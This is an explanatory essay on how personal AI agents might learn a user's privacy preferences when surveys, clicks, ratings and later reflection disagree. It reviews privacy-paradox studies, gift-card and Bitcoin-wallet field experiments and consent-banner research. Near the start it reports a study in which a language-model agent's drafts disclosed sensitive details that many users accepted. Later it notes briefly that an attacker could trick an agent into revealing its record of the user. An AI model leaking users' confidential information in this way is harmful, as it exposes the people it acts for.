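# Learning what a person wants when stated and revealed preferences diverge

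## Three signals of what a person wants, and the privacy paradox

Preference learning is any method by which a system infers what people want from their words, choices or ratings. The subject has become more practical with the arrival of personal AI agents, which act for one user and have access to that user's data and accounts. Such an agent makes many small decisions for the user, and to make them well it needs some understanding of what the user wants. But people's words, choices and ratings often conflict. Privacy is a well-documented example. People say in surveys that they value it, then hand over personal data for small rewards, and their choices shift with the wording and layout of the request. Researchers call the reported gap between people's stated concern for privacy and their readiness to disclose data the privacy paradox.

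Suppose a user tells a new agent to keep their personal data private. The next day, a news site shows the user a request to track their browsing, and they click "accept" to get to the article. A week later, the user reads that the request allowed the site to pass their browsing record to advertising companies, among other things. After thinking about it, they wish they had refused. Then another site shows a similar request, and this time the agent has to answer it.

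The instruction is a *stated preference*, what a person says they want in a survey answer, a setting or an instruction. The click is a *revealed preference*, what a person's actual choices suggest they want. Economists and marketing researchers used this distinction long before anyone applied it to AI. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), a paper about language models' own preferences, explains that statements tend to reflect ideals, intentions or the socially desirable answer, while choices reflect the trade-offs of a particular situation. The click only suggests what the user wants, because they may not mind tracking, may mind it but want the article more, may not have read the request, or may think refusing is pointless.

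The user's later wish is an example of *reflective endorsement*, which is what a person approves of after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Regret alone would not qualify, because a user who is annoyed by an uncomfortably well-aimed advertisement may know no more about tracking than before. The philosopher Iason Gabriel has described a more demanding standard, "informed preferences", which are those a person would have if fully informed and rational. Nobody can observe those directly, but people can report their considered judgements.

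The experiment in *Can Humans Oversee Agents to Prevent Privacy Leakage?* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024) closely resembles the case of the tracking request. Each of 300 people wrote a message, such as a reply to an email, and then chose between their own draft and one from a language-model agent that contained sensitive details. The researchers then explained the privacy norms at stake and asked how harmful each disclosure would be. Forty-eight percent had preferred the agent's draft or called both drafts good. By the participants' own later ratings, harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the drafts they wrote themselves and 38.4% after the choice, or 55.0% if "both are good" counts as accepting the agent's version. One participant liked the agent's draft for its structure and detail, then rated the confidential work information in it "Very Harmful". The privacy briefing may have raised the harm ratings,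 so they are at best a quick approximation to reflective endorsement.

### Where the privacy paradox came from

Brown (2001) used the phrase "privacy paradox" in *Studying the Internet Experience*, a report for the computer company HP, after interviewing about a dozen internet shoppers in England. Many of them worried in general terms about "big brother", yet all but one had a loyalty card that let a shop track their purchases. One, who held cards from several chains, explained, "I want freebies". Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, dates the name to a later article, published in 2007 by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne.

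Brown offered three possible explanations. People may object to losing control over their data more than to the collection itself. They may think a record of their groceries too trivial to matter. Or they may feel that a reasonable person ought to sound worried, much as some voters hide their real intentions from pollsters. Brown saw that asking people more questions could not settle whether the last explanation was right, and proposed giving away privacy software to see who bothered to set it up. Brown added that even this might fail, since people in a trial might use the software to look concerned.

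In *E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce*, Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt (2001) recorded what people did. In December 2000 they invited 206 volunteers, nearly all students, to a laboratory at Humboldt University Berlin to shop online for a camera or a winter jacket. Buyers spent their own money, with a one-in-ten chance of a 60% discount. The volunteers first filled in a questionnaire about which data they would reveal and under what conditions. They then signed a privacy statement. Under the harsher version, their data would go to an anonymous entity for unknown uses. In the shop, an animated sales assistant named Luci had 56 questions for them, ranging from how strong a zoom they wanted to how photogenic they considered themselves. Every question had a "no answer" button.

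The 171 shoppers in the final analysis answered about 86% of the questions on average. The researchers had used the questionnaire to class 30% of them as "privacy fundamentalists", people with strong concerns about every kind of data. This group also answered 86% of the questions, only ten percentage points less than the least concerned group. About a quarter of the fundamentalists typed in their home address, although the page gave them no reason to.

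The setting encouraged answers, because the experimenters had told everyone that the search engine would not work properly without truthful ones, and many of the questions were harmless. But in a pre-test, separate raters had judged 32% of the camera questions and 39% of the jacket questions relatively illegitimate. Even if shoppers skipped only those questions, the average shopper still answered more than half of them.

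Four years later, Acquisti and Grossklags (2005), in *Privacy and Rationality in Individual Decision Making*, collected 119 responses to an online survey, mostly from young, well-educated people. Some 89% reported moderate or high concern about privacy. Of those with high concern about the collection of details such as name and address, 87.5% had signed up for a supermarket loyalty card under their real identity. This last figure comes from a subgroup of fewer than fifty people reporting their own past behaviour. Cofone's *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, one of the later works that repeat the figure, instead describes an experiment in which almost 90% of respondents gave their name and address for a card. The same survey found that at least three quarters of the sample had taken some step to protect their privacy, such as breaking off a purchase or entering false details in a form.

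*Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (Kokolakis, 2015) reports that, for their 2007 article, Norberg, Horne and Horne asked students how willing they would be to disclose specific pieces of information. Several weeks later, a market researcher asked for the same kind of information, and the students gave away significantly more than they had said they would. Because the statement and the behaviour concerned similar items, a mismatch between a general worry and a specific act cannot explain the whole gap. But the students were predicting their own behaviour, and a person can do that badly without being confused about what they value.

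Commentators have drawn opposite lessons from these results. Solove describes one camp that takes behaviour as the better measure and argues that people who trade data for a discount must not value privacy much, so regulators should hold back. The other camp replies that biases, framing and manipulation distort behaviour, so stated concern is closer to the truth. Solove rejects the choice between them, arguing that behaviour and attitudes can differ without inconsistency because a disclosure is a decision about risk in one context, while an attitude is a general view about value.

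Developers who let an agent learn from clicks alone have in effect joined the first camp, perhaps without noticing, and those who let it follow only the written instruction have joined the second. On Solove's view, the instruction to keep data private and the click on one news site's request might both be accurate, and the mistake would be to apply either one to every situation.

### Frames, defaults and the two prices of privacy

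A *frame* is a feature of how a choice is presented, such as wording, order or default, that leaves the options unchanged. The news site can label its second button "Refuse" or "Continue with a worse experience", and the button does the same thing either way. Kokolakis cites experiments by Egelman and colleagues in which privacy-conscious smartphone users were willing to pay $1.50 extra for an app that requested less access, but only when they saw the permissions of competing apps side by side.

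The *default* is the option a person gets by doing nothing. If closing the tracking request leaves tracking on, a user who wanted tracking and a user who never noticed the request produce identical records. A *context effect* is a change in choice caused by the situation rather than the options. A user in a hurry to read an article may accept what the same user would refuse with more time. Spiekermann and colleagues suspected a similar effect in their shop, where the conversation with Luci seemed to draw people in.

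Putting a price on data protection does not remove these difficulties, because the price depends on whether the person is buying the protection or giving it up. *Willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most a person would pay to get something, here the protection of their data. For example, the user might pay the news site for a version without tracking. *Willingness to accept* (WTA) is the least a person would accept to give up something they already have, here the same protection. The site might pay the user to allow tracking. If the user placed one fixed value on an untracked browsing record, the two amounts should be fairly close.

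People tend to demand more money to give up privacy (their willingness to accept, or WTA) than they would pay to protect it (their willingness to pay, or WTP). Cofone reports that in a gift card experiment by Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, average WTA was 5.47 times average WTP, compared with a typical ratio of 2.92 for other goods. An agent that asks "would you pay to stop this?" will therefore tend to infer a much lower value than one that asks "how much would you want in exchange for allowing this?", and neither question is obviously the right one.

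### How an agent takes in each signal

Most methods of preference learning turn observations of a person into a *reward function*, a numerical stand-in for what the person wants, which developers train or ask a system to maximise. For the tracking request, the agent would accept or refuse depending on which option scored higher, and the hard part is scoring them correctly.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, propose but do not test a design for how an agent might learn a user's privacy preferences. The agent can use direct commands ("do not use my location"), choices between options it presents, and ratings of its suggestions. It can also use behaviour that the user never meant as a message, such as rewording a query to make it less specific or ignoring a certain type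 of recommendation. Zhang and colleagues count a phone's existing app permissions among these implicit signals, but a permission the user deliberately set is closer to a statement, and one they never touched may just be the manufacturer's default.

The design describes each situation by five things: whose data it is, who sends it, who receives it, what type of data it is, and on what terms it moves. The user's broad instruction to keep data private specifies almost none of these. Clicking "accept" specifies all five, although the user may not have known who the recipients were.

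The agent combines this evidence by assigning a probability to each of many candidate reward functions. Each piece of feedback raises the probability of the candidates that fit it and lowers the rest, and the agent then takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the running case, the instruction raises the probability of candidates that penalise tracking, the click lowers it, and the later regret, if the agent learns of it, raises it again. The final probabilities depend on how reliable the agent's designers assume each signal to be.

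Zhang and colleagues borrow this scheme from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores highly on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with observed behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it. In the cooperative version, the person and the system pursue the same reward, which the system does not know at first and has to learn from the person. All such methods have to assume something about how well people's actions serve their wishes, because a careful user who cares little about privacy and a careless user who cares a great deal can both click "accept", and a system cannot distinguish them from behaviour alone.

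*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) relies on ratings. People score or compare a model's outputs, and developers usually train a second model to predict those judgements, then adjust the first model to produce outputs that score highly. A rating is an opinion given on request, like a stated preference, but it concerns a specific output, as a choice does. The raters are usually not the person who ends up using the assistant, so it initially reflects what other people liked.

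Companies then add the user's stated wishes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who reported which qualities they wanted in AI responses and then rated some responses. The stated priorities revealed little about the concrete features that earned high ratings. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people conveyed their preferences to an AI more effectively through choices than through written text, apparently because they found their preferences hard to put into words.

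The agent can also ask the user. In the design by Zhang and colleagues, it explains which data an action would use, who might receive them and for how long before asking for a decision. This answer is the closest of all the inputs to reflective endorsement, because the user learns the facts before deciding. It still depends on whether the user has time to think and on how the agent frames the question.

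### Why privacy is a useful test

Privacy preferences are especially hard to learn with any of these methods. The benefit of disclosing information is immediate, while any harm comes much later. Acquisti and Grossklags noticed that their respondents protected themselves more often against nuisances they would soon feel. About 54% had put their phone number on a do-not-call list, while 82% had never placed an alert on their credit report, which guards against identity theft. A third of the people without an alert did not know they could have one, so delay is only part of the explanation.

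The harms are also hard to price. Acquisti and Grossklags asked people how likely it was that someone could identify a person from date of birth, sex and postal code alone. More than two thirds put the chance at 50% or less, although the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated that those three facts may uniquely identify 87% of Americans. People who misjudge the risk this badly can hardly name a sensible price for taking it, and the prices researchers have obtained vary widely. Kokolakis lists an auction in which people asked for an average of $57.56 to reveal their age, and a study in which participants valued their entire browsing history at about 7 euros.

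Privacy choices come up constantly, which gives a learning system plenty of data, but more data will not necessarily help. If most tracking requests make "accept" the easy button, a thousand clicks will all be biased toward accepting, and the agent will grow more certain without becoming more accurate. Researchers have measured the gap for 25 years with interviews, shop logs, surveys and auctions, so they can see where a result depends on the method. The findings may not carry over to other subjects, because the difference between the two prices is unusually large for privacy.

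Learning how a user feels about being tracked also requires tracking them, because the agent has to keep a record of what they say and do. This problem would not arise with a preference about food or music. Zhang and colleagues point out that the record is itself sensitive and that an attacker may be able to trick the agent into revealing it. A user who asked for their data to stay private therefore has reason to care how much the agent collects to find out what they meant.

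## Surveys and what statements about privacy measure

A developer who wants an agent to record less about its user can have it ask the user questions instead. Most of the evidence on how informative the answers are comes from surveys, in which almost everyone says they care about privacy. Cofone cites a 2019 Pew Research Center poll in which 81% of respondents thought the risks of data collection outweighed the benefits. *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?* (Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti, 2023) reports that, of 73 Americans presented with general statements about privacy, 96% objected to surveillance and tracking, and about 1% said privacy was unimportant to them. Because nearly every user would give the same answers to such general questions, an agent learns little about its own user by asking them.

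### How well concern predicts behaviour

To see whether more worried people behave differently, researchers ask people to rate their concern about privacy and compare the ratings with what they do. They usually summarize the comparison with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 if the two have no linear relationship and 1 or −1 if one predicts the other perfectly. *Online privacy concerns and privacy management* (Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcilar, 2017) pooled 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. More concerned people used fewer online services, shared less information and took more protective measures, but they were no less likely to use social networks. The correlation between concern and sharing information was −0.13, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to −0.07. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone with above-average concern has about a 54% chance of sharing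 less than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

A later meta-analysis by Yu and colleagues (2020) found a correlation of only −0.063 between privacy concern and disclosure, and concluded that the privacy paradox exists. Dienlin and Sun (2021), in *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, dispute this conclusion. Yu and colleagues had found no direct effect of concern on disclosure, separate from its effect on people's intentions. Dienlin and Sun reply that concern should be expected to work through intentions, because a worried person decides to share less and then does. They also found errors in the published statistics. In their reanalysis, the data fitted a small negative correlation about four times better than no correlation. They are probably right that the true correlation is not zero, but it is far too small to predict what any one user will do.

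A correlation can also miss the well-known gap between what people say and what they do, because it compares people with one another. If every user gave away twice as much as they said they would, the correlation could still be perfect. In the Berlin shopping experiment, a correlation would show that the most concerned shoppers answered fewer questions than the least concerned, but not that they still answered most of them. An agent with a single user needs to know about that shared gap as well as the ranking. A panel study by Dienlin and others is closer to the agent's situation, because it surveyed the same people three times. Those who had become more concerned also shared less than before.

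Much depends on the wording of the questions. In *Understanding the effects of conceptual and analytical choices*, Masur (2023) analysed representative surveys of the European Union from 2011, 2015 and 2019, each with about 9,000 to 11,400 respondents, in many defensible ways. The link between privacy concern and disclosure grew, shrank or lost statistical significance depending on the measure of concern, the control variables and the respondents' age. Peng and colleagues (2026) report that the measure of concern alone accounted for about 55% of the variation in Masur's results, and that questions closely related to the behaviour predicted it better than broad ones.

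The link between concern and the use of privacy settings was steadier. *Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy*, a meta-analysis of 79 studies from 2016 to 2025, reports a similar pattern, in which trusting users disclose more and concerned users take targeted steps to protect themselves. Worried people seem to change their settings more reliably than they limit what they disclose.

Masur and Ranzini (2025), in *Privacy calculus, privacy paradox, and context collapse*, repeated three well-known studies and found a positive link between privacy concern and self-disclosure instead of a negative one. This need not mean that worry makes people post, because people who post a lot have more to worry about. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which causes which.

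Wang, Dienlin and Metzger (2026), in *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media*, tried to match the questions to the behaviour. They asked 1,398 American social media users how much they worried about other people seeing their information, and separately about companies and governments. They then asked how often the same users took steps against each audience, such as limiting a post to certain contacts or avoiding posts that might interest the police. Concern about other people correlated at 0.21 with steps against other people, and concern about institutions at 0.25 with steps against institutions. Matching the audience added very little, since the mismatched pairs correlated at 0.21 and 0.22, although Wang and colleagues credit the matching for their positive results. All the behaviour was also self-reported, so the correlations may partly reflect people who like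 to describe themselves as careful doing so in both halves of the survey.

These figures may make a personal agent's prospects look better than they are. In *Understanding Information Privacy Concerns*, a synthesis of 305 empirical papers, Luu and Harrison report that users of AI-augmented systems who are concerned about privacy often keep sharing personal information.

### People who say they are not worried

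Some people also protect their privacy while expressing little concern about it. Colnago and colleagues asked 60 people what they did to protect their privacy, online and offline, and compiled a list of 77 behaviours, such as turning off location access, shielding a screen and lowering one's voice. A second group of 255 people each saw ten behaviours chosen at random from the list. On average, they had done 7.7 of the ten at least once. Three days later, 73 of these people rated 25 general statements about privacy and 20 that matched the ten behaviours they had seen.

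Of the 73, 52 (71%) had done something protective and also given a dismissive answer. Only one behaviour and one dismissive answer were needed to count, so someone who had once closed a door and agreed that "my life is an open book" would be included. The researchers also asked participants with dismissive general answers whether they were people who might not care much about privacy, and about two thirds said no. Excluding those who said no, 27% of the sample still showed a mismatch.

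The participants' explanations are more useful than the percentages. In 43% of the general mismatches, they said the protective step had itself reduced their concern. One had no worries about people seeing their information "because [of] all the settings I have in place". If an agent loosened the settings because such a user was unworried, it would remove the reason they were unworried. In 40%, participants said protection was only sometimes warranted. One was usually happy to use public wifi but would not do any banking on it.

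Not wanting something also turned out to be different from worrying about it. In about 67% of the cases where people had taken a protective step but denied the matching worry, they agreed with the matching preference. One participant who had taken steps against government spying without being worried about it called this "a stand based on my values, not my concerns". Most of the correlations above are based on scales of concern, so they may leave out people who object without worrying. An agent would do better to ask what a user wants than how worried they are.

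### Two prices for the same data

Some surveys ask people to put a price on privacy instead. Winegar and Sunstein (2019), in *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep their data private but would demand $80 a month to allow access to it. A ratio of two to one is common, partly because losses weigh more heavily than gains, but this ratio is sixteen to one, which leaves a factor of eight unexplained.

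Winegar and Sunstein point to missing information and behavioural biases. Most people do not know what a company would do with their data or what harm might follow. People who imagine selling their data can guard against the worst case by naming a high price, while people who imagine paying for privacy have good reason to offer little because they cannot tell whether the protection would work. Respondents also demanded significantly more when the survey brought to mind health data rather than demographic data, so they seem to have priced whichever kind of data they were picturing.

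The two questions also imply different owners of the data. Asking people what they would pay suggests that the company may take the data unless they do, and some people will offer almost nothing because they refuse to buy back what they consider theirs. Limited budgets also reduce what people can pay, though this can hardly matter much at $5 a month. No money changes hands in the survey, so people can ask for $80 without losing a sale. In the gift card experiment, which used real money, the ratio was about five to one, but that ratio compares averages, while the survey's ratio compares medians. The medians alone cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

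In a survey by McDonald and Cranor, which Cofone describes, most people in one group would not pay a dollar to avoid behavioural advertising, and most in another would not accept a dollar to allow it. If people had a fixed value in mind, most of them would have to value avoiding the advertising at less than a dollar and most at more than a dollar, which is contradictory.

Suppose a news site offers the user $20 a month to allow tracking. An agent that had asked how much the user would pay for privacy would take the offer, while one that had asked how much the user would accept to give it up would refuse. Winegar and Sunstein advise policymakers to give little or no attention to either figure unless someone has dealt with the missing information and the biases, and their advice applies equally to agent designers.

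### Does a gap mean a contradiction?

Solove argues that an attitude is a general view, while a disclosure is a decision about one risk. If so, general concern should not predict behaviour well. Someone can correctly think that privacy is very important and that a loyalty card is fairly harmless. Solove therefore calls it "a leap in logic" to infer from such decisions how much people value privacy in general.

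This explains why broad questions did worse than narrow ones in Masur's analysis, and why a person who is relaxed about public wifi avoids it for banking. It also fits the high rates of loyalty card use among people who worry about privacy, because there too the survey and the behaviour were about different things.

If a survey asked about the same choice people then made, Solove's distinction would no longer apply, and any remaining gap between answers and behavior would need another explanation. Some of the gap does remain. Colnago and colleagues cite studies in which attitudes to app privacy did not predict which apps people downloaded, and in which concerns about public self-disclosure did not match what people disclosed. In a 2007 study by Norberg, Horne and Horne, students disclosed more than they had predicted. In the sample of 73, 16% had taken a step mainly for privacy and then rejected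 the preference that matched it. The two prices are even harder for Solove's account to explain, because both answers are about access to the same personal data.

Solove could reply, perhaps rightly, that even these people are not contradicting themselves, since they may have changed their minds or predicted their own behaviour badly. Colnago and colleagues consider the argument over the word "paradox" largely about terminology, because the gap exists even if it has a good explanation. Whatever the mismatch is called, an agent whose user says one thing and does another has to act on one of them.

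### What an agent can take from a statement

The weak correlations show that people's statements about privacy poorly predict what they will click, but that is no reason to ignore their instructions. A user who tells an agent never to give out their home address is deciding what the agent may do, rather than predicting their own behavior. That decision stands even if the user sometimes types the address into a form without thinking.

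People are also fairly good at saying where such limits lie. When Colnago and colleagues asked about mismatches, participants volunteered specific limits. One did not mind strangers knowing harmless facts but would not say where they lived. Another kept their private networks from strangers but shared them with people they knew. These statements specify the type of data and the recipient, two of the five attributes that Zhang and colleagues use to describe a flow of information. An agent can follow them without working out how much the user cares.

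A broad statement gives much less guidance. Although 96% of the 73 participants objected to surveillance and tracking, 63% of those who rated a statement about security cameras in public did not mind being on the footage. Each participant saw only a random selection of the specific statements, so the 63% probably comes from about ten people. Still, someone could plausibly hold both views, and an agent that applied the general objection to every camera would be wrong about many of its users.

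Statements about privacy are weakest as a guide to trade-offs, especially in cases the user never pictured. A user who writes "keep my health data private" may be thinking of advertisers and employers. If a hospital then asks the agent for a list of the user's medicines, the wording covers the request, but the user may never have considered hospitals. Knowing what price the user had put on the data would not help, because the user would have set it with advertisers in mind. If there is time, the agent should ask the user whether to share the list with the hospital.

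## Field experiments on defaults, order and small rewards

An agent that asked its user about every request would save no time, so for most decisions it will have to rely on the user's past choices. Those choices are a good guide only if the user would have chosen much the same when the options were presented differently. Researchers can test this by offering many people the same options and randomly varying the presentation. Random assignment gives large groups about the same mix of careful and careless people, so a clear difference in their choices must come from the presentation.

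### Two gift cards

Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013), in *What Is Privacy Worth?*, ran such an experiment over three weekend days at a shopping mall near Pittsburgh. Their assistants asked women entering two clothing stores to fill in a short survey about spending money, a pretext for rewarding them with a gift card. Of the 349 women who took part, 92.3% came back for the card on their way out. The experiment used two kinds of card, a $10 card whose purchases nobody could link to the shopper's name and a $12 card whose purchases the researchers could link to it.

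Some shoppers received one of two cards and then learned that they could swap it for the other. Others read about both cards on a single sheet and picked one. The researchers varied which card the sheet described first.

| How the shopper met the choice | Took the $10 anonymous card | Took the $12 identified card | Anonymous share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with the anonymous card | 37 | 34 | 52.1% |
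| No starting card, anonymous card described first | 35 | 48 | 42.2% |
| No starting card, identified card described first | 16 | 44 | 26.7% |
| Started with the identified card | 6 | 56 | 9.7% |

Under standard economic theory, the four shares should be equal apart from chance. A shopper who prefers an anonymous $10 card to an identified $12 card should keep the anonymous card if they start with it and swap for it if they don't. Someone who values anonymity at 50 cents should leave with the identified card from either starting point, and someone who values it at $3 should leave with the anonymous one. Random assignment spreads both kinds of people evenly across the groups.

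In theory, the price a person would accept to give up privacy (WTA) can differ a little from the price they would pay to protect it (WTP), because sellers and buyers can start from different positions. Acquisti and colleagues removed that complication by having everyone choose between the same two final outcomes.

A fifth group chose between a $10 identified card and a $12 anonymous one, so the more private card was also worth more. In this group 95.7% took the $12 card, which suggests that shoppers understood the offer well enough not to choose at random. Acquisti and colleagues also see a preference for anonymity in this result, but a shopper who ignored the privacy terms and took the larger sum would have made the same choice. The shoppers who were not given a card to start with are better evidence of that preference. Between 27% and 42% of them gave up $2 for anonymity, and people who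 took the anonymous card often said they did not want anyone to link their name to their purchases.

Swapping cards took almost no effort because both bins were within arm's reach, yet shoppers were five times as likely to leave with the anonymous card if they had started with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large less than once in a thousand such experiments. The evidence on order is weaker, since chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 42.2% and 26.7% about once in eighteen experiments.

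The WTA-to-WTP ratio of 5.47 comes from the same table. Acquisti and colleagues assumed that everyone who took the anonymous card valued anonymity at exactly $2 and everyone else valued it at nothing, which gives averages of $1.04 (WTA) and $0.19 (WTP). No shopper named a price, so the ratio reflects how often people chose privacy and is weak evidence of how much they would have paid for it.

An agent watching these shoppers would learn little from one who kept the identified card, because nine in ten did. It would learn more from the six who exchanged it, since they went against their default and gave up $2. The 34 who exchanged the anonymous card also went against their default, but they gained $2 by doing so. The sample was narrow, and the data would have gone to researchers, whom some shoppers may have trusted more than an advertising company.

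### Pizza for friends' addresses

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could compare students' choices with their earlier ratings of how much they cared about privacy, which the shoppers had not been asked to give. In autumn 2014, a student club arranged to give each of the university's 4,494 undergraduates $100 in the digital currency Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up for a digital wallet to hold it. The club mainly wanted to get the currency into use on campus, but *The Digital Privacy Paradox* (Athey, Catalini and Tucker, 2017) used the sign-up process to study privacy. An updated version with Alex Moehring as a co-author, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026), appeared in MIS Quarterly.

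Before choosing a wallet, students rated how much it mattered to them whether their peers, the wallet company or the government could track their transactions. The researchers classed 38% as highly concerned about peers, 55% about the company and 42% about the government, counting students who skipped a question as highly concerned. They then looked at three things that varied at random during sign-up.

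In the first experiment, a form asked every student for the email addresses of five friends. A random half also saw a question offering a pizza to share in return for the names of three friends. Among the 1,543 students in this half, about 5% gave only invalid addresses when no pizza was offered and 2.5% when one was. Athey and colleagues describe this as a 54% fall and conclude that people who say they care about privacy give up data quite easily for a small reward.

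That conclusion is too strong. About 95% of the students had given at least one valid address without a reward, so the pizza can have changed the outcome for only about 44 people. The two questions were also worded differently. One asked which friends' Bitcoin addresses the student would like to know, and the other asked which friends they would like to share a pizza with. A student with no interest in anyone's Bitcoin address might type nonsense for the first question but willingly answer the second.

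Random assignment does not solve this problem, because it only decided which students saw the pizza question, and the main comparison is between two answers from the same students. A better test would ask two groups the same question and reward only one group. The addresses were also hardly secret, since the researchers checked them against MIT's online directory. The students were mainly revealing who their friends were, and the friends had no say in it.

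Stated concern did not predict who responded to the pizza. Highly concerned students responded slightly more than the others, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Trust predicted behavior somewhat better. Without the pizza, 6.4% of students with low trust in retailers as providers of financial services gave only invalid addresses, compared with 3.9% of those with high trust.

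### Wallet order and a reassuring text

The evidence from the wallet page is more convincing, because here the researchers compared groups that differed only in the order of a list. Each student saw four wallets. Two worked like banks. They kept individual transactions off Bitcoin's public record but let a company see them, and the company might have to share them with the government. The other two didn't let a company see transactions, and one of these, Electrum, was also the hardest for the government to track.

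When a bank-like wallet was listed first, 78% of students chose one, compared with 65% when one was not. Electrum was the choice of 12% of students when it was listed first and 8% when it was lower down. The share who chose a wallet that kept the company out dropped from 28.7% to 15.5% when neither wallet of that kind was listed first. Athey and colleagues present this drop as a separate effect, but it largely reflects the same shift toward bank-like wallets.

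The ratings did not help predict these choices. Students highly concerned about government tracking chose Electrum barely more often than the rest, and the order of the list affected the choices of concerned and unconcerned students by similar amounts.

Half the students also saw a table that compared the wallets on privacy, security and convenience. With the table, the order effect fell from 17.6 percentage points to 8.0 for the bank-like wallets and from 18.4 to 7.6 for the wallets that kept the company out. It did not fall for Electrum. Athey and colleagues say the table diluted the order effect only slightly, but their estimates suggest a larger reduction.

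But the table also led more students to choose the bank-like wallets, which let a company see their transactions. More than half of the students had rated this as a serious concern, though they may have decided that convenience mattered more. The extra information made students less dependent on the order of the list, but it didn't bring their choices closer to what they had said about companies. Similarly, Athey and colleagues conclude in the 2026 version that explaining the trade-offs does not stop people from going against their stated preferences.

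The third random element was a text about encryption. All the students read about a program called PGP, and half read an extra passage on how it keeps governments and internet providers from reading messages. PGP protected only the message in which a student sent their wallet address to the researchers, and did not protect their later Bitcoin transactions.

Students who read the passage then did slightly less to protect their privacy on two of three measures. Among those who kept using Bitcoin, the share who mixed their transactions with other people's to hide the trail fell by about one percentage point from 2.3%, or roughly ten students. Among users of bank-like wallets, the share who avoided linking the wallet to a bank account fell by 3.3 points from 88.2%. Neither drop is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the third measure, withholding a phone number or home address,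 showed no clear effect. Athey and colleagues call these findings "only suggestive".

These findings resemble those of an earlier laboratory experiment on misdirection by Adjerid and others (2013), involving a university social media site. As Athey and colleagues describe it, the misdirection led students to volunteer more sensitive academic information. An agent can easily cause the same problem by accident. If it announces that it has encrypted a form, the user may worry less about who will read it after it is sent.

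### Two readings of the same choices

Athey and colleagues say their results could support either of the two camps that Solove describes. If small rewards, small efforts and misleading reassurance distort people's choices, people need more protection than a notice and a choice. If people's concern about privacy fades when protecting it requires even a small sacrifice, governments should not burden companies with rules based on survey answers.

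The wallet results are a problem for the view that choices reveal preferences. Moving a wallet up a list does not change how it works, yet it changed who would see the transactions of about 13 in every 100 students. These students plausibly hardly cared which wallet they got, since by early 2016 only 13.1% were regularly active with Bitcoin and 39% had converted it to dollars. If a student took the first wallet because they did not care, the choice is poor evidence of how much privacy they want, and an agent should not treat it as a preference.

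The students' ratings are not clearly better evidence of what they wanted than their choices. The ratings came from a five-point scale on which a student could call everything very important without giving anything up, and they predicted almost none of the choices. We would need other evidence to conclude that the ratings show what students really wanted. Temptation or uncertainty about the consequences could explain why people act against a sincere concern, and Cofone argues that people only appear to give their privacy away. The MIT experiment did not separate these explanations from indifference.

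During sign-up, 55% of the students tried the optional, fiddly step of encrypting their message with PGP, although Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally seem unwilling to take "even very small actions" to preserve their privacy. Only 49% of those who tried succeeded, and the rest went back to the easier route. Some of those who tried were probably just curious about the software, but in a log of completed actions, everyone who gave up would look the same as those who never tried.

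### Consent banners

Almost everyone who uses the web has answered a request to track them, and these requests have given researchers large samples. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) showed different consent notices to 82,890 visitors of a German shopping site. The default had the largest effect. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports that acceptance in this study rose from 0.16% to 83.55% when the options were selected in advance. Some of this difference is due to effort, because visitors who see empty boxes have to tick them to accept everything.

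Wording mattered too. Utz and colleagues found, surprisingly, that visitors seemed less willing to accept a notice saying the site "uses cookies" than one saying it "collects your data". In a follow-up survey, a common reason for accepting was the belief that the site would not open otherwise.

Nouwens and colleagues installed a browser extension for 40 people in the United States, mostly students, that added consent pop-ups to the websites they visited in everyday life. Over several days or weeks, each person answered 32 pop-ups in eight designs. Taking the "reject all" button off the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, although people could still refuse on a later page. In about 93% of interactions, people never went beyond the first page.

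At the end, the researchers showed participants a picture of their answers and asked whether these matched their ideal settings. Eleven disagreed to some degree, and another eleven agreed only somewhat. The most common explanation was the design of the pop-ups. Others said that they had feared the site would not work, or that they did not know their ideal settings.

Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025), in *Designing Consent*, ran a larger version with 563 American users. Their extension also carried out each choice where the website allowed it, so the answers had real consequences. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week. When the banner showed every option plainly, they accepted all cookies 65% of the time on the assigned sites and 61% on sites they chose themselves.

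Hiding "reject all" behind a settings menu cut the rejection rate on the assigned sites by 17.8 percentage points, from 24%. During ordinary browsing it cut the rate by 9.4 points, from 14%. Acceptance rose by only 8.3 points on the assigned sites and 5.4 during ordinary browsing, much less than in the study by Nouwens and colleagues, possibly because these banners had an "X" in the corner that let people close them without answering. Changes that required no extra clicks had little effect. Moving "accept all" to the top added at most 3.8 points to acceptance, and greying out the other buttons added less than 2.

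The "X" that closes a cookie banner can mislead any system that learns from clicks. In ordinary browsing, people clicked it on 22% of plain banners. When Farronato and colleagues asked what it did, 52.2% thought it rejected cookies and 21.7% thought it accepted them. American websites usually treat it as acceptance. A site may therefore record consent from a user who believes they refused, and an agent that relies on that record will learn the opposite of what the user meant.

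A history of clicks can also make a user seem more selective about websites than they are. With the full range of designs, 68.9% of participants gave different answers on different websites, compared with only 30.8% with the plain banner. This difference may be somewhat exaggerated, because each person saw the plain banner on fewer sites and so had fewer chances to vary. Still, an agent that ignored the designs would probably mistake their effects for differences in how much its user trusts each site.

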